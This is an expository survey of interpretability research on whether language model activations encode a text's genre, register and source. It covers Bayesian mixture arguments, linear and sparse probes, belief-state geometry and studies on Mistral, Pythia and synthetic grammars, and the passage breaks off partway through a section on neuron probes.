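# Document genre, register and source in language model activations

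## Genre, register, source, and why a text predictor would track them

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Such models are trained on huge collections of writing, including court opinions, patents, novels, forum chat and program code, and the right prediction often depends on the kind of text. After "This argument is", a court opinion may well continue with "without merit", while a forum post is more likely to continue with "so dumb". In a code comment, where an argument is an input to a function, the next word is probably "optional" or "ignored".

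The three words are identical each time, so any difference between the predictions must come from the earlier text. A model that predicts well in all three places must somehow be sensitive to the kind of document. The question is whether the numbers the model computes as it processes the text encode the kind of document, and whether its predictions depend on that encoding. The answer matters to anyone who writes a prompt to look like the opening of a court opinion, hoping to get legal prose back.

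### Four properties of a text

Topic is what a text is about. Genre is a conventional kind of text that readers recognise by its purpose and form, such as a news report, a short story or a patent. Register is the pattern of language that goes with a situation of use, such as legal prose or casual chat. Source is where the text came from, such as a website or a corpus (a collection of texts for research or training). This section uses "document type" to mean genre, register and source, but not topic.

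People confuse genre and register most. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, treats them as two ways of looking at a text, with register describing its language and genre describing the category it belongs to. On that account, there is one legal register but many legal genres, including wills, affidavits and courtroom debates. Everyone recognises the obituary as a genre, but it has no register of its own because the language of obituaries ranges from humorous to ponderous.

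Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* distinguishes register features from genre features, and the difference matters for measurement. Register features run through the whole text and show up as frequencies. For example, conversation has more pronouns and fewer nouns than news reports, though both contain plenty of each. Genre features, such as the conventional opening of a letter, may occur only once, often at the beginning or end. Twenty words from the middle of a document can therefore contain a good deal of evidence about register but no genre conventions.

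Suppose a newspaper and an online forum both cover the same fraud trial. The topic is the same, but the genre, register and source differ. The newspaper runs a news report written in attributed third-person statements, while the forum has a discussion thread with questions, slang and "I think". If a forum member pastes the newspaper article into the thread, that passage keeps its genre and register, but any corpus built from the forum will list the forum as its source. If a lawyer then posts three paragraphs of courtroom English, the thread will also contain legal register under the same source label.

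Work on language models tends to use "domain" for genre, register or source, or for all three at once. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls it "an overloaded term", and Saunders (2021), in *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, separates it into provenance, topic and genre. In practice the word often means source, because training collections such as the Pile combine named sources, so each document already has a source label. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, objected that the text within a source is not uniform. Their corpus of European Union law contains the line "Viruses and virus-like organisms", and their film subtitles include a line about the International Criminal Court.

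How easily topic can be confused with genre depends on the corpus. On the open web, the two vary fairly independently. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) labelled web pages by topic and by format (style, intent and venue), which is close to genre, with 24 categories each. The normalised mutual information between the two labels was about 0.10, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means each determines the other. A corpus assembled from a handful of archives can be very different. If all the legal text is court opinions and all the chat is about video games, a classifier that has only learned legal vocabulary will look like a perfect detector of genre. Automatic grouping also tends to find topic first. When Wettig and colleagues clustered their pages by numerical summaries of the content, the clusters shared far more information with topic (0.46) than with format (0.13).

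### Prediction from a mixture

There is a simple reason to expect a good predictor to track document type. Let *x* be the text so far and *s* the source it comes from. If the training text is a mixture of sources, the best possible prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) is

p(next | x) = Σₛ p(next | s, x) · p(s | x)

The first factor is the prediction of a specialist who knows the source. The second is the probability of each source given the text so far, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

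p(s | x) = p(x | s) · p(s) / Σₛ′ p(x | s′) · p(s′)

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) uses a training corpus that includes 10.5 billion words of court opinions, 15 billion of news and 25 billion of Reddit comments. If a text comes from one of these three sources, realistic prior probabilities are about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the text contains the fragment "This argument is". The rates below are invented but plausible.

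| Source | Prior p(s) | Occurrences per million words | Prior × rate | Posterior p(s given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 0.2 | 36 | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| News | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Reddit | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

Three words have moved court opinions from the least likely source to the most likely. Suppose "without" follows with probability 0.30 in court opinions, 0.10 in news and 0.02 on Reddit. With the updated weights, the mixture of the three specialists' forecasts gives it 0.72 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.224. With the original weights, it would give 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If that token is "without", updating the source weights cuts the penalty from 3.3 bits to 2.2, a large reduction for one token.

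Each new word updates the weights again. If the next word is "without", the weight on court opinions rises to 96%. If it is instead "dumb", which has a probability of 0.04 on Reddit, 0.001 in news and 0.0001 in court opinions, the weight on Reddit rises from 25% to about 99%.

Human readers also identify genre more accurately when they have more text. Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, asked people to sort passages into 11 genres, with three annotators for each passage. The majority vote matched the true label for 68% of single sentences and 81% of five-sentence passages. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?", a line from a work of fiction, as conversation.

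Gururangan and colleagues built the mixture formula into a model directly. Their network has a separate block of weights, an "expert", for each of eight sources, and for text of unknown origin it applies Bayes' rule to weight the experts. The weights rarely settle on one source. Reddit text came out at roughly 80% Reddit, 11% general web pages and 8% news, which fits the pasted newspaper article above. The weighting was worth having, too. On kinds of text absent from training, an equal blend of the experts reached a perplexity of 20.1 in the largest model, and Bayesian weights with a running prior brought that down to 17.1. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.)

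Ordinary language models have no such experts and usually no source labels. Gururangan and colleagues gave ordinary models these labels by putting a source token before each stretch of text. Perplexity fell from 19.9 to 19.2 in the smallest model and from 13.6 to 13.4 in the largest, with no gain at the two sizes in between. One reading is that a capable model can already infer from the text most of what a label would add. That fits the mixture argument, although four model sizes are weak evidence for it.

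### An account of ideal behaviour

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, extended this reasoning from sources to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". They argue that this ability comes from the coherence of training documents, each of which has a hidden "concept" that stays fixed from start to finish. A model has to infer this concept to continue the document well. Their example of a concept is encyclopedia biographies, which typically go from name to nationality to occupation. A concept can be narrower than a genre, but the inference has the same form, with an integral over concepts in place of the sum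 over sources.

Xie and colleagues model a document as generated in two steps. They draw a concept θ, then produce the tokens from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token at each move. The concept θ fixes the probabilities of the moves. Given a prompt with *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes as exp(n · r), where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If *r* settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's relative weight goes to zero as examples accumulate. A string of unrelated examples doesn't look like a training document, since "German" rarely leads straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal in the limit of many examples, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins destroy.

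The proof assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, so it is a result about the distribution and holds for any perfect predictor, regardless of its internal mechanism. The accompanying experiments used small models and synthetic data. In them, larger models learned better from context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory does not explain. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same framework, describing a language model's output as inference over latent concepts.

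The mixture formula has the same limitation. It is an identity of probability theory, and a network can satisfy it, exactly or approximately, without computing p(s | x) anywhere. A large enough set of rules about the last few words would come fairly close. Whether real models represent something like p(s | x) is an empirical question about their internals.

### Activations, directions and probes

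Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, a second component (the MLP) processes each token on its own, and both add their output to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer ℓ and one token position *t*, written h(ℓ, t). The main model studied in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

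Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so h(ℓ, t) depends only on the tokens up to *t*. It can hold at most p(s | x) about the source, where x is the text up to *t*. For example, an activation at the third word of a document cannot reveal a genre that only becomes clear in the second paragraph.

A direction is a fixed vector *v* in the space of activations, and the dot product v · h measures how far an activation points along it. The cheapest way to get a direction for a document type is to subtract class means:

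v = mean of h over court opinions − mean of h over forum posts

This takes no training beyond the averaging, and it picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups, including topic. Averages can also mislead in subtler ways. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated text using a hidden variable that stepped around a ring of eight states, then trained a small transformer on it. The eight class means fell into ring order, but much of that order came from activations just after a step, which still carried traces of the previous state. When only the text before the first step was used, the ring disappeared from the main axes, and only a targeted search found a fainter one.

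A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. For two document types the usual choice is logistic regression:

P(court opinion | h) = σ(w · h + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Researchers freeze the language model, run labelled texts through it, save the activations, and fit the probe's weights *w* and offset *b* to make the correct labels probable. Then they score the probe on held-out texts. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, for instance, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained genre probes on activations averaged over a passage.

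The logistic form also connects to the Bayes example, because w · h + b is a log-odds, and Bayes' rule in log-odds adds the evidence from each new stretch of text to the prior. For court opinions against Reddit, the worked example gives ln(0.2/0.5) + ln(36/5) = −0.92 + 1.97, or about 1.06. If a model kept a running total like this along one direction of the residual stream, a logistic probe could read it directly, though a network need not store the information that way. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary, look for such directions without labels.

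### Readable is not the same as used

A probe that succeeds on new texts shows that a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to recover the label. It doesn't show that the model's own predictions depend on that information, since an activation with thousands of entries reflects many properties of the input words. Jerpelea trained a second transformer on ordinary text with no planted variable, and a probe on that model still guessed the hidden state better than chance, even though the model had no reason to track it. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues guarded against some of this by repeating their probes on a copy of the network with random weights. If a probe does better on the trained network than on the copy, training contributed something to its success, but the comparison doesn't show what the model does with the information.

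To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers change the activation and observe the output. They can set a direction to zero (ablation), overwrite an activation with one from another text (patching), or add a direction during generation (steering). Two 2026 studies of hidden Markov models show that a model may or may not use what a probe finds. In one, Balcells and colleagues gave six open models long random-looking strings of the letters F, Q and V and probed for the belief state, which is the ideal observer's p(hidden state | text so far). The probes recovered it well, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers patched or steered the part of the activation that the probe had picked out, prediction stayed about as accurate as in the untouched model. Putting in an unrelated belief made prediction much worse, so the models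 were using what the probe had found.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a task that required real belief tracking, a probe could read the belief from the first three layers. Patching those layers did not steer the output, even when the patch replaced the whole residual vector, but patching later layers did. A probe for document type could likewise be reading information that steers the output or information that doesn't, and its accuracy can't distinguish the two.

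## Reading genre from hidden states, layer by layer and token by token

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether a classifier can identify a text's genre from a language model's activations. They ran paragraphs through the open model Mistral-7B and trained classifiers on the activations alone to distinguish stories, instructions, code and other kinds of text. The classifiers were almost perfect on text that a Mistral model had written, but much less accurate on human-written web pages.

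### Probing paragraphs in Mistral-7B

The study divides text into "chunks", usually paragraphs. For the machine-written collection, the researchers wrote 68 open-ended prompts by hand and had an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B generate similar ones, for a total of 669. The same model then answered each prompt in at most 500 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo divided the answers into chunks and labelled them, and human reviewers removed mislabelled chunks. This left 1,159 instructional chunks, 699 explanatory, 548 of speech, 542 narrative and 290 of code.

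The human-written texts came from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a set of web pages in which each register label applies to a whole page. The researchers merged CORE's many fine categories into eight: news report, informational, opinion, sports report, personal blog, persuasion, discussion and instructional. The largest category is news report, with 6,992 texts, and the smallest is instructional, with 214.

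The researchers ran each text through Mistral-7B and recorded the residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs at every layer. They averaged these over the tokens, so a paragraph of any length became one vector per layer. Then they rescaled every entry to zero mean and unit variance, trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the vectors, and tested them on the other 20%.

The classifiers were scored by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category. A category's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of texts given the category's label that belong to it, and recall R is the share of texts in the category that are given its label. Suppose a test set holds 90 news reports and 10 sets of instructions, and a classifier labels six of the news reports as instructions and four of the sets of instructions as news.

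| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 84/88 = 0.95 | 84/90 = 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Instructions | 6/12 = 0.50 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.55 |

The classifier is right 90% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.74 because that score gives small categories as much weight as large ones. Instructional texts make up under 1% of the CORE data but account for an eighth of the score, and only about 43 of them would be in the test set.

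The best macro F1 was 0.98 on the machine-written chunks and 0.71 on CORE, where always answering "news report" would score about 0.06. Scores rose with depth in the network. Classifiers that used the random-weight copy of the network did worse on both collections.

### Is genre a direction?

The study's scores don't establish that genre is a direction in Mistral's activation space, because the evidence has several gaps.

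The score of 0.98 comes from text that Mistral models wrote themselves. Instruction-following models tend to write each kind of text in a stock manner, and one of the study's sample stories begins "Once upon a time, in the heart of the bustling city". The five categories may therefore be easier to tell apart than they would be in human writing. CORE is human-written, so it provides a check on this, but it also has more categories, and some of them (opinion, persuasion, personal blog) overlap. The drop to 0.71 could come from human authorship, harder distinctions or both. Testing the five original categories on human-written text would separate these explanations, but the study did not do this.

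The way the researchers divided the data may also have raised the scores. They describe an 80/20 split but no rule for keeping chunks of the same answer in the same set. If the second paragraph of a story about an inventor called Archimedes is in the training set and the third is in the test set, a classifier can succeed by recognising Archimedes. The best scores quoted are also the highest across many classifiers and layers, which biases them slightly upward.

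The researchers used Lazy Predict, a tool that runs many standard classifiers with default settings. Some of these, such as nearest neighbours and random forests, are not linear. A nearest-neighbour classifier can succeed when stories form several separate clusters with code in between, in which case no single direction would measure how story-like an activation is. The best score from a mix of linear and non-linear methods therefore shows only that the activations contain the information in some easily learned form. A high score from a linear method would support the claim about directions. With thousands of numbers per activation, a linear probe might well do about as well, but that is a guess.

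The largest gap is the lack of a word-count baseline, a classifier given only how often each word occurs in the chunk. Code is full of brackets and instructions are full of imperative verbs, so such a classifier might come close to 0.98 without a language model. The random-weight copy is a partial substitute, because it assigns each word an arbitrary vector, and averaging those vectors over a paragraph gives a scrambled summary of the word counts. But a trained network also gives similar words similar vectors, so a classifier trained on recipes containing "stir" can make use of "whisk". The trained network could outperform the random copy for this reason alone, even if it represented nothing about genre beyond the meanings of individual words. The rise with depth is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since the word vectors are already present at the bottom of the network.

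### Single sentences from novels

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, did compare language models with word counts, and on a harder task. They took sentences of 20 to 50 words from 30 novels by 30 authors, six novels in each of five genres: fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. For author identification, they used a second collection of 81 novels by 27 authors. In both collections, they kept one whole novel per genre or author out of training.

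In their main experiments, they fine-tuned the models instead of probing frozen activations, continuing to train the weights until each model wrote out the name of the genre or author. This measures what a model can learn to extract from a sentence, which may be more than its activations held beforehand. The two best models, Llama-3 8B from Meta and Flan-T5 XL from Google, named the right genre more than 70% of the time (chance is 20%) and the right author more than 50% of the time (chance is under 4%). The word-count classifiers were less accurate but still well above chance.

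Most of the test sentences came from novels that the models had partly seen in training. On the withheld novels, the two models scored roughly 50% for genre, about 2.5 times chance. Much of what they had learned was therefore specific to particular books. The 50% figure is based on five books, one per genre.

A model might also remember a famous novel from its original training. To check, Hicke and Mimno asked the models, before any fine-tuning, to name the author of each excerpt. Llama-3 named the right author for 42% of the excerpts in the genre collection, and Flan-T5 XL for 0.2%. When they instead asked the models to choose from a list of genres, Llama-3 was correct for 57% of excerpts and Flan-T5 XL for 44%. Flan-T5 XL could almost never name the author, so it probably wasn't recalling the genres either. Its 44% is the study's best evidence that a language model has usable information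 about literary genre before fine-tuning.

Hicke and Mimno then altered the test sentences to find which cues the fine-tuned models used. Removing punctuation or capital letters hardly changed genre accuracy. Masking proper nouns lowered accuracy by about 4 points for Flan-T5 XL and about 9 for Llama-3, averaged over the genre and author tasks. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy far more, and Flan-T5 XL fell below the word-count classifier. Its advantage over word counts had depended on word order, although some of the drop may have occurred because scrambled sentences are unlike anything in its fine-tuning data.

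For each author, they also averaged Flan-T5 XL's internal vectors for every word to measure how distinctively that author uses words in context. Authors with more distinctive usage were easier to identify (a correlation of −0.57 between accuracy and similarity to the average). They found no such relationship for genre, but with only five genres they could hardly have detected one.

### Which layers

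It makes sense that genre is easier to read from later layers, since it depends on many words together. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of 16 language models and found information about a word's dictionary form mainly in the early layers, while information about its grammatical form was spread more evenly. If early layers mostly represent individual words, evidence that accumulates over a paragraph should be easier to read in later ones.

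Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that intermediate layers often provide better input for other tasks than the last layer does. *Where meaning lives* (2026) likewise reports that the last layer is rarely the best place to read psycholinguistic properties such as word frequency. In that study, the best layer also depended on how the model's activations were turned into a single vector. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used one method, averaging over the chunk, which mixes late tokens with early ones that had little context before them.

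*Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens, 2026 workshop paper) compared four instruction-following models, including Mistral-7B, layer by layer. Its categories were 16 kinds of task, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, so they are only loosely comparable to genres. Linear probes could read some categories at earlier layers than others, and the pattern was broadly similar across the models. In Mistral-7B, probe accuracy fell in the late layers, whereas Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues found that genre kept getting easier to read.

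Bouwens had only 215 prompts, about 13 per category, and warned readers against trusting the exact order in which categories appear. Like Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues, Bouwens standardised the activations before probing. With the same models, prompts and categories, probing the raw activations gave an ordering whose rank correlation with the original was only 0.287, where 1 means identical orderings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Scaling each activation to the same length lowered the correlation to 0.101. Comparisons across models were also limited, because with 16 categories the study had an 80% chance of detecting a rank correlation only if the true value was about 0.65 or higher. A claim such as "fiction becomes readable at layer 12 and news at layer 17" would need much more data and a check that it holds under different scalings. The general rise with depth is a coarser and probably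 more reliable claim, but none of these studies tested it for genre under different scalings.

### How fast text gives itself away

An average over a whole paragraph can't show when the information about genre arrives. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) describe a reader, human or machine, narrowing down a text's language, then its genre, author and attitude. How fast the reader can do this depends on how the candidates differ. "Mr. Wonka" rules out a Harry Potter book at once, because each series has names that the other lacks. If two sources use the same words at different rates, the reader needs many words to tell them apart, just as it takes many tosses to tell apart two coins with different biases.

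Registers differ largely in rates, so a reader should need a fair amount of text to tell them apart by those rates alone. Suppose 15% of words in conversation are pronouns and 5% in news reports (invented figures). Each word of a conversation then adds, on average,

0.15 · ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 · ln(0.85/0.95) ≈ 0.07

to the log-odds in favour of conversation. Starting from even odds, it takes about ln(20)/0.07 ≈ 43 words to reach 20 to 1. Real readers have many cues besides pronouns and get there sooner.

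Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on coin-toss sequences, each produced by one coin from a bag of coins with different biases. The networks' errors at each position closely matched those of an ideal observer. With many coins in the bag, the ideal observer's extra uncertainty after ℓ tosses is about 1/(2ℓ) (in natural-log units), so doubling the number of tosses halves it. When the coin was fair, the networks' predictions at first got worse with more evidence, because the first toss always makes a coin look biased. Similarly, an unrepresentative opening to a text could briefly make a model's predictions worse.

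### An artificial language with hidden rules

Genre has no exact definition, so nobody knows the correct estimate of it at each token of a real document. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, built an artificial language in which the hidden category is exact. Every sequence starts as a single symbol, and at each of five levels a rule replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, so a finished sequence has between 32 and 243 tokens. Each level has two alternative rule sets, one of which is chosen at random for the whole sequence. These five choices define 32 possible grammars and, like a document's type, shape the whole text without appearing in it.

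Higuchi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on these sequences, with five slots before each sequence. For some models, the slots before half of the sequences held the true rule choices for the first one, three or five levels. All other slots held a blank marker. Another model was trained with only blanks. In the main tests, the slots were blank for every model, so each had to infer the rules from the sequence alone.

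The probes were linear classifiers, one for each rule choice, applied to activations averaged over five consecutive tokens. A prediction counted as correct only if every choice down to a given level was right, so guessing succeeds half the time for one level and 1 time in 32 for all five. On the first five tokens, the probes could recover rule choices from the model trained without labels but were close to chance for models trained with three or five labels. By 50 to 100 tokens, this difference had largely disappeared. Probes at layers 1, 5, 8 and 12 gave similar results, so the early difference was not due to the information being at another layer.

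Higuchi and colleagues explain the gap with the mixture formula, replacing the source with the rule choices. Training with labels makes it easier to learn what each set of rules predicts, because the labels indicate which rules apply. But it gives the model less practice at inferring the rules from the text, and the model needs that practice when the text is short and has no label.

They also tested whether the models could write in the language. They gave each model the opening of a sequence, let it finish, and checked the result against the grammar. The table shows the share of grammatical sequences.

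| Levels labelled in training | 1-token prompt | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

With five-token prompts, the model trained on all five labels never produced a grammatical sequence, while the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time. Higuchi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which labels hurt performance on short prompts and improve it on long ones. The harm on short prompts is clear, but at 50 tokens the models with one or three labels lead by only two or three points, about the size of the reported spread, and the model with all five labels is slightly behind. The grammar check also accepted any mixture of the alternative rules, so a sequence could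 pass without following the same grammar as its prompt.

Higuchi and colleagues also found almost no difference between the models in next-token loss at several positions in real sequences, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. At position 5, the loss was 0.8867 without labels and 0.8866 with all five labels. A model that could not identify the rules after five tokens should predict the next few tokens worse. The researchers argue that better use of the rules compensates for less accurate inference of them, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every position they measured. A linear probe could also miss information that the model stores in another form, but that would not explain why the model fails to write grammatical sequences.

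If a genre probe fails on a short text, that doesn't prove the text lacked evidence of its genre. All these models read the same five tokens and differed only in their training. Web addresses placed before real pages may have a different effect from five perfectly informative labels.

### A probability or just a label?

A genre probe is trained on texts that each have a single label, such as narrative or code. If it outputs "70% narrative", the 70% is the probe's confidence after fitting those labels. It doesn't show whether the model's own representation of genre is graded, as the mixture argument suggests, or closer to all-or-nothing. To find out, researchers need to know the correct probability for each text and check whether the activations track it.

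Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for small artificial processes. They trained a transformer on strings from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. The ideal observer updates its belief state *b*, the probabilities of the three states, after every token *x*:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) · P(x, j | i) / Σₖ Σᵢ b(i) · P(x, k | i)

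Here P(x, j | i) is the chance that the process, when in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and doubt in the middle. For this process, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai, Marzen and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-number activations to the ideal beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the map's output. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation, the output collapsed to a point. This network's activations carried graded probabilities, because if they had encoded only the most likely state, all the outputs would have been at the three corners.

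In a second process, several different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token and differ only about later ones. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² of 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). No single layer represented all the distinctions between beliefs, and the researchers found the full set only by joining the activations of all layers. A genre probe that reads one layer at a time could miss information spread across layers in this way.

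This work bears on genre because a source is a hidden state that never changes within a document. If the process can't leave state *s*, the update becomes b′(s) ∝ b(s) · P(x | s), which is Bayes' rule for sources. Shai, Marzen and colleagues point out that different users in the training data would be separate components of this kind, which a model has to identify from context. They did not test such a case, since all their processes had a single connected set of states. Riechers and colleagues trained on mixtures of separate sources, but they compared the networks' predictions with ideal predictions and did not probe the activations for p(source | text).

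The later study of six open language models by Balcells and colleagues has a similar gap. A model reading the study's random-looking letter strings has to infer both which process is producing the letters and which state that process is in. Predictions kept improving for the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the main probes used only tokens after 15,000, by which point the model had presumably identified the process. The graded beliefs that the study found therefore concern the state within a process, whereas genre corresponds to the process itself. Linear fits can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. For three of the four families of processes, activations from much simpler strings also fit the beliefs surprisingly well.

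Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, came closer to genre in ordinary prose. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short machine-written stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how well a genre such as adventure applied. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by probability, to get a continuous score. Then they ran the stories through the model without any question and trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence. On new stories, the probes predicted the model's own ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations therefore encoded graded information about genre even when the model hadn't been asked about it. The rating need not be a probability, though, since a story that is certainly an adventure can still rate only 6 out of 10 for adventure. The probes also did nearly as well on unrelated concepts,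 with an error of 0.11, so the result isn't particular to genre.

A model's graded estimate may not lie along a straight line in its activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested a model on strings of integers drawn from distributions with different means and spreads. The activations for different inferred means and spreads lay on smooth, curved surfaces. If genre works the same way, a single direction will separate clear cases well but give wrong estimates for mixed ones, such as a news article quoted in a forum thread.

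Genre might also share its directions with topic. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on five hidden processes running in parallel, with each visible token standing for one combination of their outputs. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 10. The networks ended up using about 10, with each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Tracking the processes separately loses no information as long as they stay independent once the token is known. Genre and topic don't meet that condition, because both influence which word appears. A text containing "defendant" could be a court opinion on almost anything, but if it is a news report, it is probably about crime. A language model might still keep genre and topic partly separate, because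 the small networks tended to use separate subspaces early in training even when this made their predictions worse.

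## Recovering which training corpus a text came from

Source labels are recorded facts, unlike genre labels, which depend on someone's judgement. If a language model was trained on a corpus with named parts, researchers can check whether its activations reveal which part a new document belongs to.

A probe can recover which corpus a text came from using a model's activations when the sources are as different as patents and program code. In small models, a single neuron can be enough. But such sources are also easy to recognise from the text itself, so a successful probe is not very surprising. Experiments that switch the neurons off are more informative.

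### Clusters without labels

Aharoni and Goldberg tested whether a model's activations separate sentences by corpus without labels. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five corpora: film and television subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals and interface text. They averaged the model's last-layer activations over each sentence, then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which treats the averages as a fixed number of overlapping clusters and estimates how likely each sentence is to belong to each one.

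They named each cluster after the corpus that contributed the most sentences to it, then measured purity, the share of all sentences that land in a cluster named after their corpus. With five equal corpora, purity can't fall below 20%. It also tends to rise with the number of clusters (10,000 clusters of one sentence each would be perfectly pure), so using five clusters is the strictest test.

| Model | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 15 clusters |
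|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 54% | 68% | 73% |
| GPT-2 | 70% | 85% | 83% |
| BERT-base | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| RoBERTa-large | 81% | 89% | 90% |

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, so its row shows how well clustering works with word meanings alone. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words and can use the text on both sides of a token. GPT-2 is the only model in the table that predicts the next token, like the models discussed so far. Aharoni and Goldberg computed the scores above after compressing the vectors to the few directions along which the vectors varied most, and GPT-2's result depends most on this step. Without it, GPT-2 fell to 38% with five clusters, below word2vec's 46%, while BERT-base barely changed.

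The sentences that BERT-base put in the wrong cluster averaged 12 tokens, against about 20 for the whole collection. Of the 372 sentences wrongly placed in the subtitles cluster, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. One was "What is Avonex?", from the medical documents. This error makes sense if the cluster reflects conversational register. Topic would explain the other clusters equally well, since translations of the Koran and software manuals have few subjects in common.

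### The Pile and the Pythia models

Aharoni and Goldberg's labels identified the source of each sentence, but the models had not necessarily been trained on those sources. The Pile is a public training collection of about 800 gigabytes, divided into named subsets. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia family of language models on it, so for these models a label such as "US patents" does identify part of the training data.

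Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used this for a direct test. They took 8,413 passages of 512 tokens from nine subsets:

- GitHub program code
- FreeLaw court opinions
- emails from the energy company Enron
- Hacker News discussions
- US patents
- Wikipedia articles
- Stack Exchange questions and answers
- arXiv papers
- PubMed abstracts

The passages came from the part of the Pile reserved for testing. The models had therefore trained on each source but, barring duplicates, not on these passages. Each passage began at a random point in its document, which makes telltale openings less useful. The researchers turned the nine labels into nine yes-or-no tasks, such as telling patents from everything else, and ran them on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

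### Probes with only a few neurons

The MLP in each layer computes a long list of intermediate values, called neurons, before it adds its output to the residual stream. The smallest Pythia model has 12,288 neurons in total, and the largest has 524,288, or 16,384 per layer. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes it plausible that single neurons mean something. There is no similar reason to expect single entries of the residual stream to mean something.

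Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that can put weight on at most *k* neurons in a layer instead of all of them. They averaged each neuron's activation over the passage. Choosing the neurons is hard because one layer of the largest model contains 134 million possible pairs and about 10¹⁹ possible sets of five. The simplest method calculates the difference between the class means for each neuron and keeps the *k* neurons with the largest differences. A slower method, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats. The slowest method searches for the provably best set, with a limit of one minute per search.

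The choice of method made little difference. The table shows average held-out F1 scores across more than 100 tasks, from parts of speech to document source.

| How the neurons are chosen | 1 neuron | 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Difference in class means | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| Search for the best set | 0.83 | 0.90 | 53 |

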